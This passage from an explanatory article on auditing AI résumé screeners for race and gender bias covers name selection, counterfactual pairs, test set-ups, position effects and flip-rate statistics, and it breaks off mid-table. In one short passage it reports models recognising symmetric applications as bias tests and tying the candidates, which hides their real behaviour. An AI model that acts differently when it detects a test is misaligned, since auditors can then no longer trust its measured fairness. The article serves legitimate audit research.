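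A surname can strengthen or undo the racial signal of a first name. Only 17.8 percent of Gaddis's respondents read a white first name as white when it came with a Hispanic surname. Gaddis also describes three teams that studied similar questions about employers at around the same time and reached different conclusions about racial discrimination. One team, which signaled race only through the surname, found no discrimination. A weak signal is a plausible explanation, though the studies also differed in other ways.

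### Names as a sample

Because each name carries its own associations, an auditor has to treat the names in a test as a sample from all those that could have stood in their place. The number of names limits how precise the result can be. Suppose the auditor gives m names per group to the same set of résumés and collects n scores per group. If names within a group differ in their effect on the score, with a standard deviation of τ, and a single score varies for other reasons with a standard deviation of σ, then the gap between the groups has a standard error of roughly

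√( 2τ²/m + 2σ²/n )

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured gap and the true one. Testing more résumés increases n and shrinks the second term, but it does not change the first. With two names per group, the first term is τ², so the standard error cannot fall below τ however many résumés are tested. With twenty names per group, the limit falls to about 0.32τ.

Ul Haq and colleagues used two names per group. They report that JEV scored résumés with women's names 0.16 points higher than those with men's names, a statistically significant difference. They tested significance by repeatedly resampling the résumés, not the names, so the result is good evidence about those four names on other résumés but weaker evidence about other women's and men's names. Researchers usually want a gap to be about twice its standard error, which here would require names of the same gender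 to differ by no more than about 0.08 points. Ul Haq and colleagues acknowledge that their results may depend on the names they selected.

Gaebler and colleagues used twenty pairs of first names and surnames for each combination of race and gender. They drew 100,000 real names from North Carolina's voter file, trained a statistical model to predict race and gender from them, and kept the twenty with the highest predicted probability for each group. Using twenty names makes the results depend less on any one name, but these are the most distinctive names in each group rather than typical ones. In Gaddis's New York data, only 18.9 percent of Black children had a first name more common among Black mothers than white mothers. A hiring algorithm might treat a Black applicant called Joshua quite differently from one called DaShawn, and a test with only distinctive names would not reveal the difference.

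Many researchers have reused lists of names from earlier studies. Gaddis found 89 correspondence studies that used names to signal race, and 37.5 percent of them took their names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from another well-known list. Fewer than one in five had tested how people perceived the names. Reuse is riskier with language models, whose training data may well include the famous studies and their lists. A safer procedure is to draw new names from public records, test them, give each one to many résumés, and publish the average score for each name. The analysis should resample both names and résumés, so that the stated uncertainty covers both.

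### Checking the pairs

Changing the name on a résumé can make it conflict with other details. Gaebler and colleagues removed references to a husband or wife, to being a mother or father, and to the applicant's ethnic background or appearance. They also removed the locations of jobs held during college, which might have contradicted the university they had assigned. Names already in a public dataset can also conflict with a change. In one dataset that Ul Haq and colleagues used to measure accuracy, the creators had replaced the candidates' names with a woman's name. Adding "Gender: Male" without checking the names would create a contradiction in every résumé.

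Both copies also need the same kind of edit. When Ul Haq and colleagues added a man's name to résumés that had none, JEV ranked them 0.37 places lower on average. Adding a woman's name lowered the rank by 0.12 places. Comparing only the women's versions with the nameless originals would suggest a penalty for women, even though the men's versions dropped further.

A program can easily replace a name, but rewriting a whole profile in another gender is harder, and researchers often use a language model to do it. Jouanneau and colleagues instructed theirs to change as little as possible, and a person then reviewed every pair. Errors were fairly rare. The model mainly altered technical terms unrelated to gender, changed the gender of other people in the profile, or changed the formatting. Any of these errors could affect a score. If a rewritten profile scored lower because it had lost the name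 of a programming language, for instance, the auditor might mistake the difference for gender bias.

Only one person checked those pairs, a limitation that Jouanneau and colleagues acknowledge. An auditor can also have a program list every word that differs between the two versions, then compare the list with the changes needed to switch the candidate's gender. Dates, skills, employers and qualifications should never appear on the list. Two people can then review the remaining differences independently, without knowing the scores, and discard any pair that either of them rejects.

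A manipulation check tests whether the system associates the signal with the intended group. For a language model, the simplest version is to show it the finished application and ask for the applicant's race or gender, as Gaebler and colleagues did. An embedding model only produces vectors, but the auditor can test whether a simple classifier can predict the intended group from them.

A weak signal makes bias look smaller than it is. Suppose a system deducts d points whenever it takes an applicant to be Black, and nothing else about the name matters. If it identifies a share p of the Black names as Black, and mistakenly does the same for a share q of the white names, the measured gap is

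d × (p − q)

With a deduction of 3 points, p = 0.65 and q = 0.05, the audit would find a gap of 1.8 points. If p and q were equal, it would find no gap, however biased the system was. A result of "no difference" therefore means little without a manipulation check. Even a model that passes the check by naming an applicant's race when asked may not have used that information when it scored the résumé.

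The auditor should also change only one attribute at a time. When Ul Haq and colleagues tested ethnicity through names, they used names of a single gender in all versions of each résumé, so that gender could not account for any difference in the results. Age is much harder to isolate because, as Jouanneau and colleagues note, it is closely tied to years of experience. An auditor who moves a graduation date back twenty years must either invent twenty more years of work or leave a twenty-year gap. The extra work makes the older applicant better qualified and the gap makes them less qualified, so the auditor has to decide which career makes a fair comparison.

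### The president of the women's engineering society

Suppose an applicant named Emily lists "president of the women's engineering society." What should the man's version say?

The literal counterpart of "president of the women's engineering society" is "president of the men's engineering society," but it has a different meaning because most engineers are men, so a men's society would exclude a minority rather than support one. Leaving the line unchanged under a man's name produces an unusual candidate, and a system might react to that unusualness. Deleting the line removes evidence of leadership. "President of the engineering society" keeps that evidence, but the general society may be larger and harder to lead, so a higher score might reflect a more impressive post.

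An additional control can help to separate these explanations. Keep Emily's name on every copy and vary only the society, as in this invented example:

| Line on Emily's résumé | Score |
|---|---|
| President of the engineering society | 80 |
| President of the evening students' engineering society | 77 |
| President of the women's engineering society | 76 |

Emily scores 4 points lower when she leads the women's society than when she leads the general one. She scores 3 points lower when she leads a society for evening students, which has no obvious link to gender. Most of the 4-point drop could therefore come from leading a more specialized group, which leaves 1 point for the word "women's". This assumes that the two specialized societies are equally impressive. The auditor can try several such controls, but none will match exactly.

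*Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses a legal dispute with a similar structure. An employer fires a man for being married to a man. A woman married to a man would have kept her job, so by that comparison his sex made the difference. A woman married to a woman would also have been fired, so by that comparison it did not. Which comparison is right depends on whether sexual orientation is part of what we mean by sex and on why the law protects people from sex discrimination, rather than on any fact about the employee.

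The practical solution for the engineering society is to run two tests. In the name test, both copies can say "president of a student engineering society", which keeps the leadership experience and removes the conflict. In the second test, the auditor varies the society and reports the result as the effect of that membership. The name test alone would miss a system that penalizes the word "women's", which matters because women engineers do list such societies on their résumés.

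### Whether race or sex can change alone

These methods all assume that an applicant's race or sex is separate from the rest of the résumé. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) gives the usual test of whether race caused worse treatment, which is to ask what would have happened to the person "had their race and only their race been different". Some critics reply that this question has no answer, because nobody can change a person's race at the moment of a decision.

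Issa Kohler-Hausmann, a professor of law and sociology, thinks this debate misses the real problem. In *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking* (2019), Kohler-Hausmann points out that it is possible to change how others see a person's race, as the comedian Eddie Murphy did when he disguised himself as a white man for a television sketch. Kohler-Hausmann objects that treating race as a switch misdescribes what race is, and therefore what is wrong with racial discrimination.

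Weinberger recounts Kohler-Hausmann's example of an imaginary society in which Royals wear purple capes and carry sticks, and everyone else steps off the sidewalk to let them pass. An anthropologist could put a cape on someone and measure how pedestrians react. But an anthropologist who reported that people were responding to capes would have misunderstood the society. People step aside because of a whole system of rank that extends beyond any single encounter.

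*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) extends the argument to the causal diagrams behind many definitions of algorithmic fairness. Such a diagram has a box for sex, with arrows to things like career goals, choice of department and admission. Calculating what each arrow contributes requires assuming that one can be altered without changing the others, which is called modularity. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex, as a social category, violates this assumption because its supposed effects are part of what makes the category what it is.

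They compare sex to being Catholic. A thrown rock causes a window to break, and the rock and the window exist independently of each other. Belief in the Pope's infallibility, by contrast, helps make Catholicism the religion it is. An individual Catholic can reject the belief, so an experimenter could describe one who does. But that wouldn't isolate the effect of "Catholic" without the Pope, since the meaning of the word still depends on him. In the same way, they write, math is "a male-y thing" in our society. Someone who reads an engineering degree under a woman's name therefore learns about a woman in a field that people associate with men, and the degree doesn't have that meaning under a man's name.

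Hu and Kohler-Hausmann compare sex with earlobes to explain why sex discrimination is wrong. Rejecting applicants with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps unkind, but we have no special law against it. If sex were merely a bodily trait, rejecting women would be the same sort of act. Rejecting women is worse because being a woman affects how people are treated in many parts of life, including which careers others encourage them to pursue. They conclude that a test that excludes those patterns to isolate the effect of sex also excludes what made the question matter. They also reject the usual grounds for separating direct from indirect effects of sex, a distinction that the name swap depends on.

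This argument weakens an audit's negative results more than its positive ones. If gender consists partly of things like typical careers, a system that ignores names but marks down careers typical of women is still responding to gender. But a system that ranks Emily above Lakisha on otherwise identical résumés has treated the two applications differently, regardless of how race is defined.

### Three replies

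One way to defend the test is to make a narrower claim about what it shows. Greiner and Rubin (2011), whose proposal Weinberger summarizes, suggest that experiments on discrimination change the decision-maker's perception of race rather than race itself. This suits résumé tests well because everything that happened before the decision-maker perceived the applicant's race, including schooling and past jobs, counts as background. The experimenter can hold it fixed without imagining a different life for the applicant. For software, the corresponding moment is when the application enters the system.

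Weinberger finds this too narrow. We can conclude that a hiring committee discriminated without knowing who on it noticed the name, or when. Perception also can't replace race throughout a causal account, because the present employer's perception does not explain why an applicant had worse opportunities years earlier. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* argues, more basically, that although researchers can test for discrimination, every such test relies on a theory of what race is and a view of what treatment is fair given what race is. Studies of perception rarely state either, so their results look more neutral than they are.

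Weinberger also reports that Sen and Wasow (2016) describe race as a "bundle of sticks", which might include a name, a neighborhood, a way of speaking and skin color. Some of these are easier to change than others, and any one experiment changes only a few. On this view, race is a social construct, but researchers can still run experiments on it. The view also fits the finding that names carry class, since an experimenter who changes a name may be changing two sticks at once. Weinberger objects that the metaphor doesn't explain why researchers choose the names they do. Changing "Emily" to "Susan" also changes a name, but it doesn't test for racial discrimination. Changing "Emily" to "Lakisha" does, because readers take "Lakisha" as evidence of the applicant's race, and being evidence of race doesn't make a name part of race.

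Weinberger's own proposal starts from the fact that, outside the experiment, the signal tracks the category, so people in different racial groups tend to have different names. The experimenter leaves the category alone and sets the signal to the value it would probably have had if the category had been different. Any change in the outcome then shows the category's influence through that signal. Weinberger compares this with testing whether authenticity affects the price of a painting. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer could list a genuine painting as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The test works even though the value of authenticity is a social construct. Likewise, putting a cape on a commoner would show whether pedestrians treat Royals and commoners differently, though it would not explain why Royals have their privileges.

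The method works only when the auditor can list the signals that need to change. Weinberger illustrates this with a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate, in which a man spoke Hillary Clinton's words and a woman spoke Donald Trump's. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton even more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. It is unclear whether this was evidence against gender bias, because audiences judge a smile differently on a man and on a woman, so perhaps the actor should have smiled less. But then perhaps he should also have changed his gestures and tone, and the list has no clear end. Weinberger concedes that at that point the question of what gender caused no longer has a definite meaning.

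A written application is much easier to adjust than a debate, because the text is finite and an auditor can go through it line by line. A bookkeeper's list of software skills can stay the same when the name changes. But the meaning of a line about the women's engineering society, like that of Clinton's smile in the debate, depends on the person's gender. Weinberger also admits that the proposal can't separate race from class, because choosing the names already involves a view about where one ends and the other begins.

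So the replies answer part of the objection by explaining how changing a name can reveal discrimination even if race is a social construct and nobody can alter it in isolation. They do not establish that the rest of the résumé is free of race or gender, and Weinberger doesn't claim that they do. Weinberger says that holding qualifications fixed rests on a moral assumption that an employer may consider them.

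### From the effect of a name to the effect of gender

A well-built test measures the effect of a signal, such as how much particular names changed the scores of particular résumés. To call this an effect of gender or race, we need reasons to think the system responded to the attribute and not to something else the signal conveys. Those reasons can come from a manipulation check, from similar results across many names, including names matched on class and age, and from similar results across different kinds of signal.

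In JEV's results, names and explicit labels had similar effects for gender but not for ethnicity. The line "Gender: Female" and women's names both raised scores slightly. A name can suggest class or age, but the explicit line suggests neither, so gender is the simplest explanation for both results. The four Asian names lowered scores by 0.11 points compared with white names, while the line "Ethnicity: Asian" made no significant difference. An auditor could report that those names lowered the score, but not yet that the model marks applicants down for being Asian. Applicants with such names would be at a disadvantage either way. Someone who regards names as part of ethnicity could reasonably call this ethnic discrimination, but would have to argue for it on that basis.

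## Presenting the candidates to the system

Once the counterfactual pairs are ready, the auditor has to decide which other candidates, if any, to present with each copy. The system can score a copy alone, rank it against the same competitors each time, rank it in a pool where everyone's signal has changed, or choose between it and a single rival. The same system can appear biased in one set-up and neutral in another.

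### One changed candidate

Scoring each copy alone gives the cleanest measure of a gap, because no other applicant affects the result. Embedding models always score résumés this way. The auditor learns which version scores higher and by how much. The other applicants' scores determine whether the gap keeps anyone from getting an interview.

To find that out, the auditor can swap one copy for the other while keeping the competitors in the pool fixed, as in the example of Emily and Lakisha. The auditor can then restore the original application and repeat the process for each of the other candidates in the pool.

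If the system scores every résumé separately, the auditor can work out all these ranks from stored scores. If a language model receives the whole list at once, the auditor has to run it again for each change, because changing one candidate's name can also alter the order of the others.

### Changing everyone at once

Another option is to change the signal for every candidate and rank the whole pool again. This seems more thorough, but it hides the simplest kind of bias. Suppose that five men apply for a job and that the system deducts 10 points from any woman:

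| Candidate | Score as a man | Score as a woman | Rank if all are men | Rank if all are women | Rank as the only woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 84 | 74 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 79 | 69 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| D | 75 | 65 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| E | 68 | 58 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When all five candidates are presented as women, each loses 10 points and the ranking stays the same. When only one is presented as a woman, she falls by one place on average, and if that candidate is B, she drops out of a shortlist of two.

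The average signed rank change would be zero even if the deduction varied between candidates, because the ranks of n candidates always add up to n(n + 1)/2. In this set-up, only the scores can reveal a penalty that all women share.

Ranking everyone again does show whether the signal affects some candidates more than others. If a woman's name hurt only candidates with career gaps, those candidates would fall behind the other women. To also see whether the signal helps or hurts candidates overall, the auditor can give women's names to a random half of the pool and men's names to the rest, rank the candidates, then swap the two groups' names and rank them again. In the example, if A, C and E have women's names in the first ranking and B and D have them in the second, the average rank across both rankings is 3.8 for women and 2.2 for men.

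### The ManpowerGroup audit

In an audit published in August 2026, Yashwant and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, changed every candidate at once. They ranked 100 base candidates for each of five jobs, then made nine variants of every candidate and ranked the candidates in each variant separately, so candidates competed only with others in the same variant. Some of the base candidates were qualified for the job and others were not, so that the audit could also detect a signal that helped unqualified people.

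All nine variants scored slightly higher than the baseline on average, by between 0.0013 and 0.0074 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. Ranks changed more noticeably, by a mean of between 4.30 and 5.33 places, ignoring direction. A small score change can move a candidate several places if the scores are close together. If 100 scores are spread evenly over a range of 0.2, neighbors are about 0.002 apart, and a candidate whose score changes by 0.01 moves about five places. Some scores rise and others fall, so the average barely changes.

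Yashwant and colleagues argue from this that auditors should check ranks as well as scores. That is sound advice, but their own ranks cannot show which group does worse, because each group's résumés were ranked only against each other. On average, the variants scored higher than the base résumés, but the baseline may explain part of this. The paper describes the base résumés as free of names, ages and other personal details, yet it classes them as those of a young man with a French name. If they lacked those details, adding any personal information might have raised the score, and scores did rise for the three variants that describe men with French names. The audit was also run only once, so it cannot show how much the ranks would have changed if the signals had stayed the same.

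The audit flagged one variant, V06, because its candidates moved an average of 5.33 places in rank, above the limit of 5. V06 describes an older woman with a disability, so it differs from the baseline in gender, age and disability. The paper's introduction describes variants that change one characteristic at a time, but none of the nine changes gender alone. A variant describing an older man with a disability, who also speaks Arabic, crossed the shortlist boundary as often as V06, in 3.2 percent of cases. V06 also had the largest increase in score, and the only statistically significant one. The flag is therefore not evidence of bias against women, or even against older women with disabilities. To find out what caused the movement, the auditors would need variants that change only gender, only age and only disability, as well as the combination, in case the system treats older women differently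 from older men.

The audit's "impact ratio" is also misleading. An impact ratio normally compares the selection rates of two groups. Here every group has 100 candidates and 10 shortlist places, so every selection rate is 10 percent and the ratio could only be 1. Yashwant and colleagues calculate something else:

ratio = baseline shortlist members who stay on the shortlist / baseline shortlist places

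The lowest value was 0.84, meaning 42 of the 50 shortlisted candidates across the five jobs kept their places. The eight who lost theirs had the same gender, age and disability signals as the eight who replaced them. Any change in the shortlist lowers this ratio, including random variation between runs. The ratio is also 0.84 if the auditor starts with the variant's shortlist and changes everyone back to the baseline. The ratio therefore measures how stable the shortlist is, and cannot identify a disadvantaged group.

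The audit's check on its résumés has a similar problem. A language model wrote the variants and might have accidentally altered the candidates' qualifications. Yashwant and colleagues propose to detect this by comparing each variant's similarity score with the baseline's. But the audit also uses the difference between these scores to measure bias, so a large difference could mean either a badly written variant or a biased system.

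The auditors could run a better test with the existing scores. They could take one candidate's V06 score, rank it among the other 99 baseline scores for the same job, and count the places gained or lost. Since V06 scores were higher on average, these candidates would probably have gained a little.

### A forced choice between two

*Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) tested 22 language models by showing them two résumés at a time, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and asking which candidate was better qualified. The experiment covered 70 occupations with ten job descriptions each, and every pair appeared twice, with the names swapped the second time. In 30,690 valid answers, the models chose the woman 56.9 percent of the time. All 22 favored women by a statistically significant margin.

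When the same models rated the résumés one at a time, on a scale from 1 to 10, the gap almost disappeared. Women's ratings were higher by a standardized difference of 0.09, which researchers usually call negligible, and no single model showed a significant gap.

Rozado's explanation is that comparing two candidates brings out biases that stay hidden when a model rates them separately. That may be right, but a forced choice can also magnify an existing preference, because it records which candidate came out ahead but not by how much. If a model always gave the woman's copy of a résumé 78.1 and the man's copy 78.0, it would choose the woman every time, even though a tenth of a point would seldom change a shortlist.

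The amount of magnification depends on how closely matched the candidates are. Suppose that a model adds δ points for a woman's name, and that the difference in quality between the two résumés follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation s. The woman wins with probability

P = Φ(δ/s)

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. With a bonus of half a point, the results are:

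| Standard deviation of the quality gap, s | Share of choices that favor the woman |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | almost 100% |
| 1 point | 69% |
| 5 points | 54% |
| 10 points | 52% |

The preference is the same in every row. In this simple model, Rozado's 56.9 percent corresponds to a bonus of about a sixth of s. The ratings could have missed a bonus of that size, because a model that rates both résumés 8 out of 10 may still slightly prefer one. So the two experiments may be consistent with each other, but they don't rule out Rozado's explanation.

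Rozado acknowledges that the résumés were more alike than those in a typical applicant pool, but points out that employers often choose between similar finalists. The result is therefore most relevant to a system that chooses between two closely matched candidates, and is a poor guide to the initial screening of several hundred applications, where most candidates are well above or below the cutoff.

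### Who is listed first

The order of the résumés mattered more than gender in Rozado's experiment. The models chose the first-listed candidate 63.5 percent of the time, and 21 of the 22 significantly favored that position. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) found a weaker effect when 20 models chose between people for things like promotions and loans. Those models chose the first-listed person 57.2 percent of the time.

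Other models favor later positions. All four models in *Can AI Judge You?* picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and two of them picked it half the time or less when it came first. In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) found that models can favor the first position when the candidates are strong and later positions when they are weak. An auditor therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount, and has to balance the order within the test.

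With two different résumés, that takes four runs:

| Run | Listed first | Listed second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Résumé 1 as Emily | Résumé 2 as Greg |
| 2 | Résumé 1 as Greg | Résumé 2 as Emily |
| 3 | Résumé 2 as Greg | Résumé 1 as Emily |
| 4 | Résumé 2 as Emily | Résumé 1 as Greg |

Across the four runs, each name comes first twice and appears on each résumé twice. A model that always picks the first candidate, or always picks résumé 1, will choose Emily in exactly two of them. Runs 1 and 2 alone would balance gender in the same way, but résumé 1 comes first in both, so the auditor could not tell whether that résumé won because of its content or its position. If the résumés are identical apart from the name, two runs are enough, because swapping the names and swapping the order produce the same text.

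Balancing the order stops a position effect from looking like a gender effect, but a strong position effect can still hide a preference for one gender. In the example above, with s = 1 and a half-point bonus for women, adding a two-point bonus for being listed first means the woman wins about 99 percent of the time when she comes first and 7 percent when she comes second. The average is 53 percent, compared with 69 percent without the position effect. Auditors should therefore report the results for each order as well as the average.

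Labels can also affect which candidate a model chooses. Rozado also replaced the names with "Candidate A" for every man and "Candidate B" for every woman, and the models chose A 52.3 percent of the time. The difference disappeared when Rozado alternated the labels, which suggests that the models favored the label "A" rather than men. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) separated the effect of labels from that of position in lists of 15 résumés by shuffling the labels while keeping the best match in a fixed position. One model had seemed very good at finding the best match when it came first, largely because the first résumé always had the label "A".

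### Allowing a tie

If two applications are equally good, the most accurate answer may be that neither is better. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested the effect of allowing that answer on nine open-weight models. The résumés differed only in an activities and interests section that hinted at the applicant's ethnic background. When the models had to choose one candidate, the selection-rate ratio in comparisons with Anglo candidates was 0.39, which looks like severe discrimination. When they could declare a tie, seven of the nine did so in at least 94 percent of comparisons. When the models scored each résumé separately, the scores of minority and Anglo candidates differed by less than 0.13 points out of 100.

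Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it does exaggerate how strongly ethnicity affects the models' judgments of quality. But Castleman, Shen and colleagues note in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) that many real systems do not let the model abstain. The ratio would matter for applicants screened by such a system, because the model would have to choose.

Some models pick a winner even when they could declare a tie. In the same study, Gemini 2.5 Pro abstained on 99 percent of equally qualified pairs for software engineering jobs, while the small model Llama 3.1 8B abstained on only 18 percent.

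A tie is also weak evidence of fairness if the two texts are identical. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five recent models to rank four applications and told them that ties were allowed. When the applications were otherwise identical, the models tied all four every time, whether the applicants differed in race or only in a detail like a hobby. When asked the purpose of such a request, the models described it as a test of fairness or bias 89 percent of the time, but they never gave that description for an application they had rated alone.

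To make the test less obvious, Vohra and Ravikiran gave the four candidates different qualifications and rotated the races through every level of quality and every position in the list. The ties disappeared, and the models described only 2 percent of these requests as bias tests. No racial or gender difference remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. Being listed first still raised a candidate's rank by 0.11 places on average. Auditors who need to compare candidates side by side can use the same rotation, but they need many lists to detect a small effect.

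### Matching the test to the deployed system

The right set-up depends on how the employer uses the software. If the software scores résumés separately and sorts them, asking it to choose between two candidates tests a decision it never makes. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which used both methods, acknowledges this about its head-to-head comparisons. If the software uses a language model to reorder a list of twenty, the auditor should submit lists of twenty, changing one candidate at a time and rotating the order.

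An audit should use the employer's actual prompt, because a shortened one can fail to reveal bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with models that showed little bias under a simple prompt. They then added details such as a company's name, location and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. With these additions, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent, in favor of Black and female candidates.

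Model settings may matter too. Vohra and Ravikiran reran two models with step-by-step reasoning switched on, and the average advantage for Black applicants fell from 0.075 to 0.009 points on a five-point scale. The estimates were too imprecise to show that reasoning caused the drop, but the possibility is a reason to test with the live system's settings.

The candidate pool should resemble the employer's real applicants in quality and in how closely their scores cluster. If a model compares candidates directly, the others in the pool can affect which one it chooses. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now old, could change their choice between two candidates when a third joined the list.

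The cut-off determines which score gaps affect a decision. *Can AI Judge You?* compared four models' scores with their own yes-or-no recommendations and found that the cut-off that best matched the recommendations ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100. One of the models, MiniMax-M3, lowered a software engineer's average score from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed from the résumé, but still recommended the candidate every time. A three-point penalty for a name changes the outcome only for candidates who would otherwise score less than three points above the cut-off. If everyone in the test pool scores far above or below the cut-off, the audit will find no changed decisions, but the employer could still be rejecting real applicants because of their names.

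## Measuring the difference in score, rank and shortlist

The runs give the auditor two scores, two ranks and two shortlist outcomes for each counterfactual pair. Audit reports usually condense these into a few averages, and a system can look alarming on one average and harmless on another.

Suppose each pair of résumés has a man's version and a woman's version. The mean score difference is the woman's score minus the man's, averaged over the pairs. The signed rank change is her rank minus his, so a positive number means the woman's version ranked lower. The absolute rank change is the number of places between the two versions, regardless of direction. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which only one version reaches the shortlist. Shortlist overlap is the share of pairs in which both versions reach the shortlist, counting only pairs in which at least one does.

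Here are four invented pairs, each tested against unchanged competitors, with a shortlist of ten:

| Pair | Score difference | Rank as a man | Rank as a woman | Signed rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 6 | 12 | +6 |
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | +0.4 | 15 | 11 | −4 |
| 4 | −0.2 | 30 | 32 | +2 |

The mean score difference is −0.2 points. The woman's version ranks one place lower on average, and the mean absolute rank change is three places. Only pair 1 flips, so the flip rate is 25 percent. Pairs 1 and 2 each have at least one version on the shortlist, but only pair 2 has both, so the overlap is 0.5.

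In pairs 1 and 2, the candidate scores half a point lower as a woman than as a man, but the drop changes her rank only in pair 1. The candidate in pair 1 scores 75.5 as a man and 75.0 as a woman. Six competitors score between the two (75.4, 75.4, 75.3, 75.2, 75.2 and 75.1), so she ranks six places lower. The candidate in pair 2 scores 90.5 as a man and 90.0 as a woman. The nearest competitors score 94 and 85, so her rank stays the same.

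The score difference therefore better measures how the system responds to the name, while the rank and shortlist measures better show what an applicant loses as a result. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026), which changes how a résumé presents the same abilities, points out that a flip is not necessarily a mistake, since it may correct an initially wrong decision.

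### Two systems with 1,000 pairs each

Two invented systems show why an auditor needs both the flip rate and the gap between the groups.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions shortlisted | 90 | 90 |
| Only the man's version | 40 | 150 |
| Only the woman's version | 20 | 150 |
| Neither version | 850 | 610 |
| Men's shortlist rate | 13% | 24% |
| Women's shortlist rate | 11% | 24% |
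| Gap | 2 points | 0 |
| Impact ratio | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Flip rate | 6% | 30% |
| Shortlist overlap | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Changing the name rarely changes System A's decision, but two-thirds of the changes favor men. It changes System B's decision five times as often, in 300 of 1,000 pairs, and those changes favor men and women equally often. An auditor who reported only the gap or the impact ratio would find no problem with System B, and one who reported only the flip rate would rank System A as better and miss that it favors men.

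The flip rate also depends on how many weak applications the test includes. If the auditor added another 1,000 pairs to System A in which neither version came near the shortlist, the flip rate would drop from 6 to 3 percent and the gap from 2 points to 1, though the system would be no fairer. The impact ratio and the overlap would stay the same, because neither depends on pairs in which both versions miss the shortlist. Among the 150 pairs in System A with at least one version on the shortlist, the name decided the outcome in 40 percent.

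To find out whether luck could explain System A's gap, the auditor can use McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs that flipped. The other 940 pairs treated the man and the woman alike, so they give no evidence about which the system prefers. If it has no preference, each flip is like a coin toss, and 60 flips should split roughly 30 to 30. The actual split was 40 to 20. With b for the flips that favor men and c for those that favor women, the test statistic is

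χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

For System A, the statistic is 19²/60, or 6.02. By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 percent of the time, which here requires a statistic above 3.84. Chance alone would produce a value of 6.02 or higher about 1.4 percent of the time. This is decent evidence of a preference for men, though it would be unremarkable if it were the largest value from fifty such tests. For System B, the statistic is effectively zero.

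The −1 in the formula is a continuity correction, which adjusts for flips being counted in whole numbers. Without it, the statistic for System A would be 6.67 and the conclusion would be the same. The correction matters more when there are few flips. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and found that the mid-p version performs well in small and moderate samples, where the traditional exact test is too cautious.

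McNemar's test also requires fixed competitors. In a cohort design like that of Yashwant and colleagues, another candidate replaces each one who drops off a full shortlist, so b always equals c. They list the test among their checks, but it could not have detected a difference.

Each invented system resembles a real model. In the Black–white test by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5-turbo returned a yes for only the white applicant in 953 pairs and for only the Black applicant in 443. Its flip rate was 5.8 percent and its gap was 2.1 points, close to System A's. GPT-oss-120b had twice the flip rate, 11.7 percent, but its flips split 1,382 to 1,421, a difference well within the range of chance.

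System B's balance has at least two explanations. Its scores may vary a lot between runs, in which case the name has nothing to do with the flips. Or it may have strong preferences that cancel out. Suppose half the pairs were for engineering jobs, where 120 flips favored men and 30 favored women, and the other half were for nursing jobs, with the numbers reversed. The total would still be 150 to 150, but the McNemar statistic for each occupation would be 52.8. Comparing System B's flips with its noise floor would test the first explanation, and breaking the results down by occupation would test the second.

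### The Malt benchmark

In November 2026, Jouanneau and colleagues at the French freelancing company Malt published a benchmark that measures size and direction separately. They condensed 660,000 real freelancer profiles and 124,000 project records into 134 occupations with typical skills. A language model then wrote 4,019 fictional profiles, 200 short search queries and 200 longer project briefs. Another model rated how well each profile fitted each query and brief, producing about 1.6 million ratings. These ratings let the benchmark measure whether a system finds suitable people as well as whether it responds to gender.

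The fictional data seem reasonably realistic. Three people rated 80 pairings of a brief and a profile, and the model's ratings matched theirs about as often as theirs matched each other's. Training an embedding model on the fictional data also made it better at matching real freelancers, by about 80 percent as much as training on real data did. But the profiles have a smaller vocabulary than real ones and cover mainly white-collar technology work.

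The fairness test uses the 669 pairs described earlier, each made up of a profile and a "twin" with different gendered words, in English, French, Spanish, German and Dutch. The test ranks the two versions separately against the same competitors, whose profiles never change:

rank = 1 + number of competitors with a higher score

The benchmark then reports three numbers. One is the mean absolute rank change. Another is the overlap between the two versions in the top ten. The third, the rank-biserial correlation, measures direction. To calculate it, the researchers order all the nonzero rank changes by size, giving 1 to the smallest, 2 to the next and so on. They add up these numbers separately for changes that favor the feminine version (W⁺) and the masculine one (W⁻):

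RBC = (W⁺ − W⁻) / (W⁺ + W⁻)

The correlation is −1 if every change favors the masculine version, +1 if every change favors the feminine one, and near 0 if they balance. Suppose three twins move, one by a single place in favor of the feminine version and the others by two and five places in favor of the masculine. Ranked by size, these changes give W⁺ = 1 and W⁻ = 2 + 3 = 5, so the correlation is −4/6, or −0.67. It would be the same if the largest change were 500 places instead of five. Twins that don't move are left out, so a model that moved one twin in a thousand by one place could still have a correlation of −1.

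Jouanneau and colleagues tested eleven embedding models. Three of their results on the project briefs show why all three numbers are necessary:

| Model and language | Mean absolute rank change | Direction | Top-ten overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
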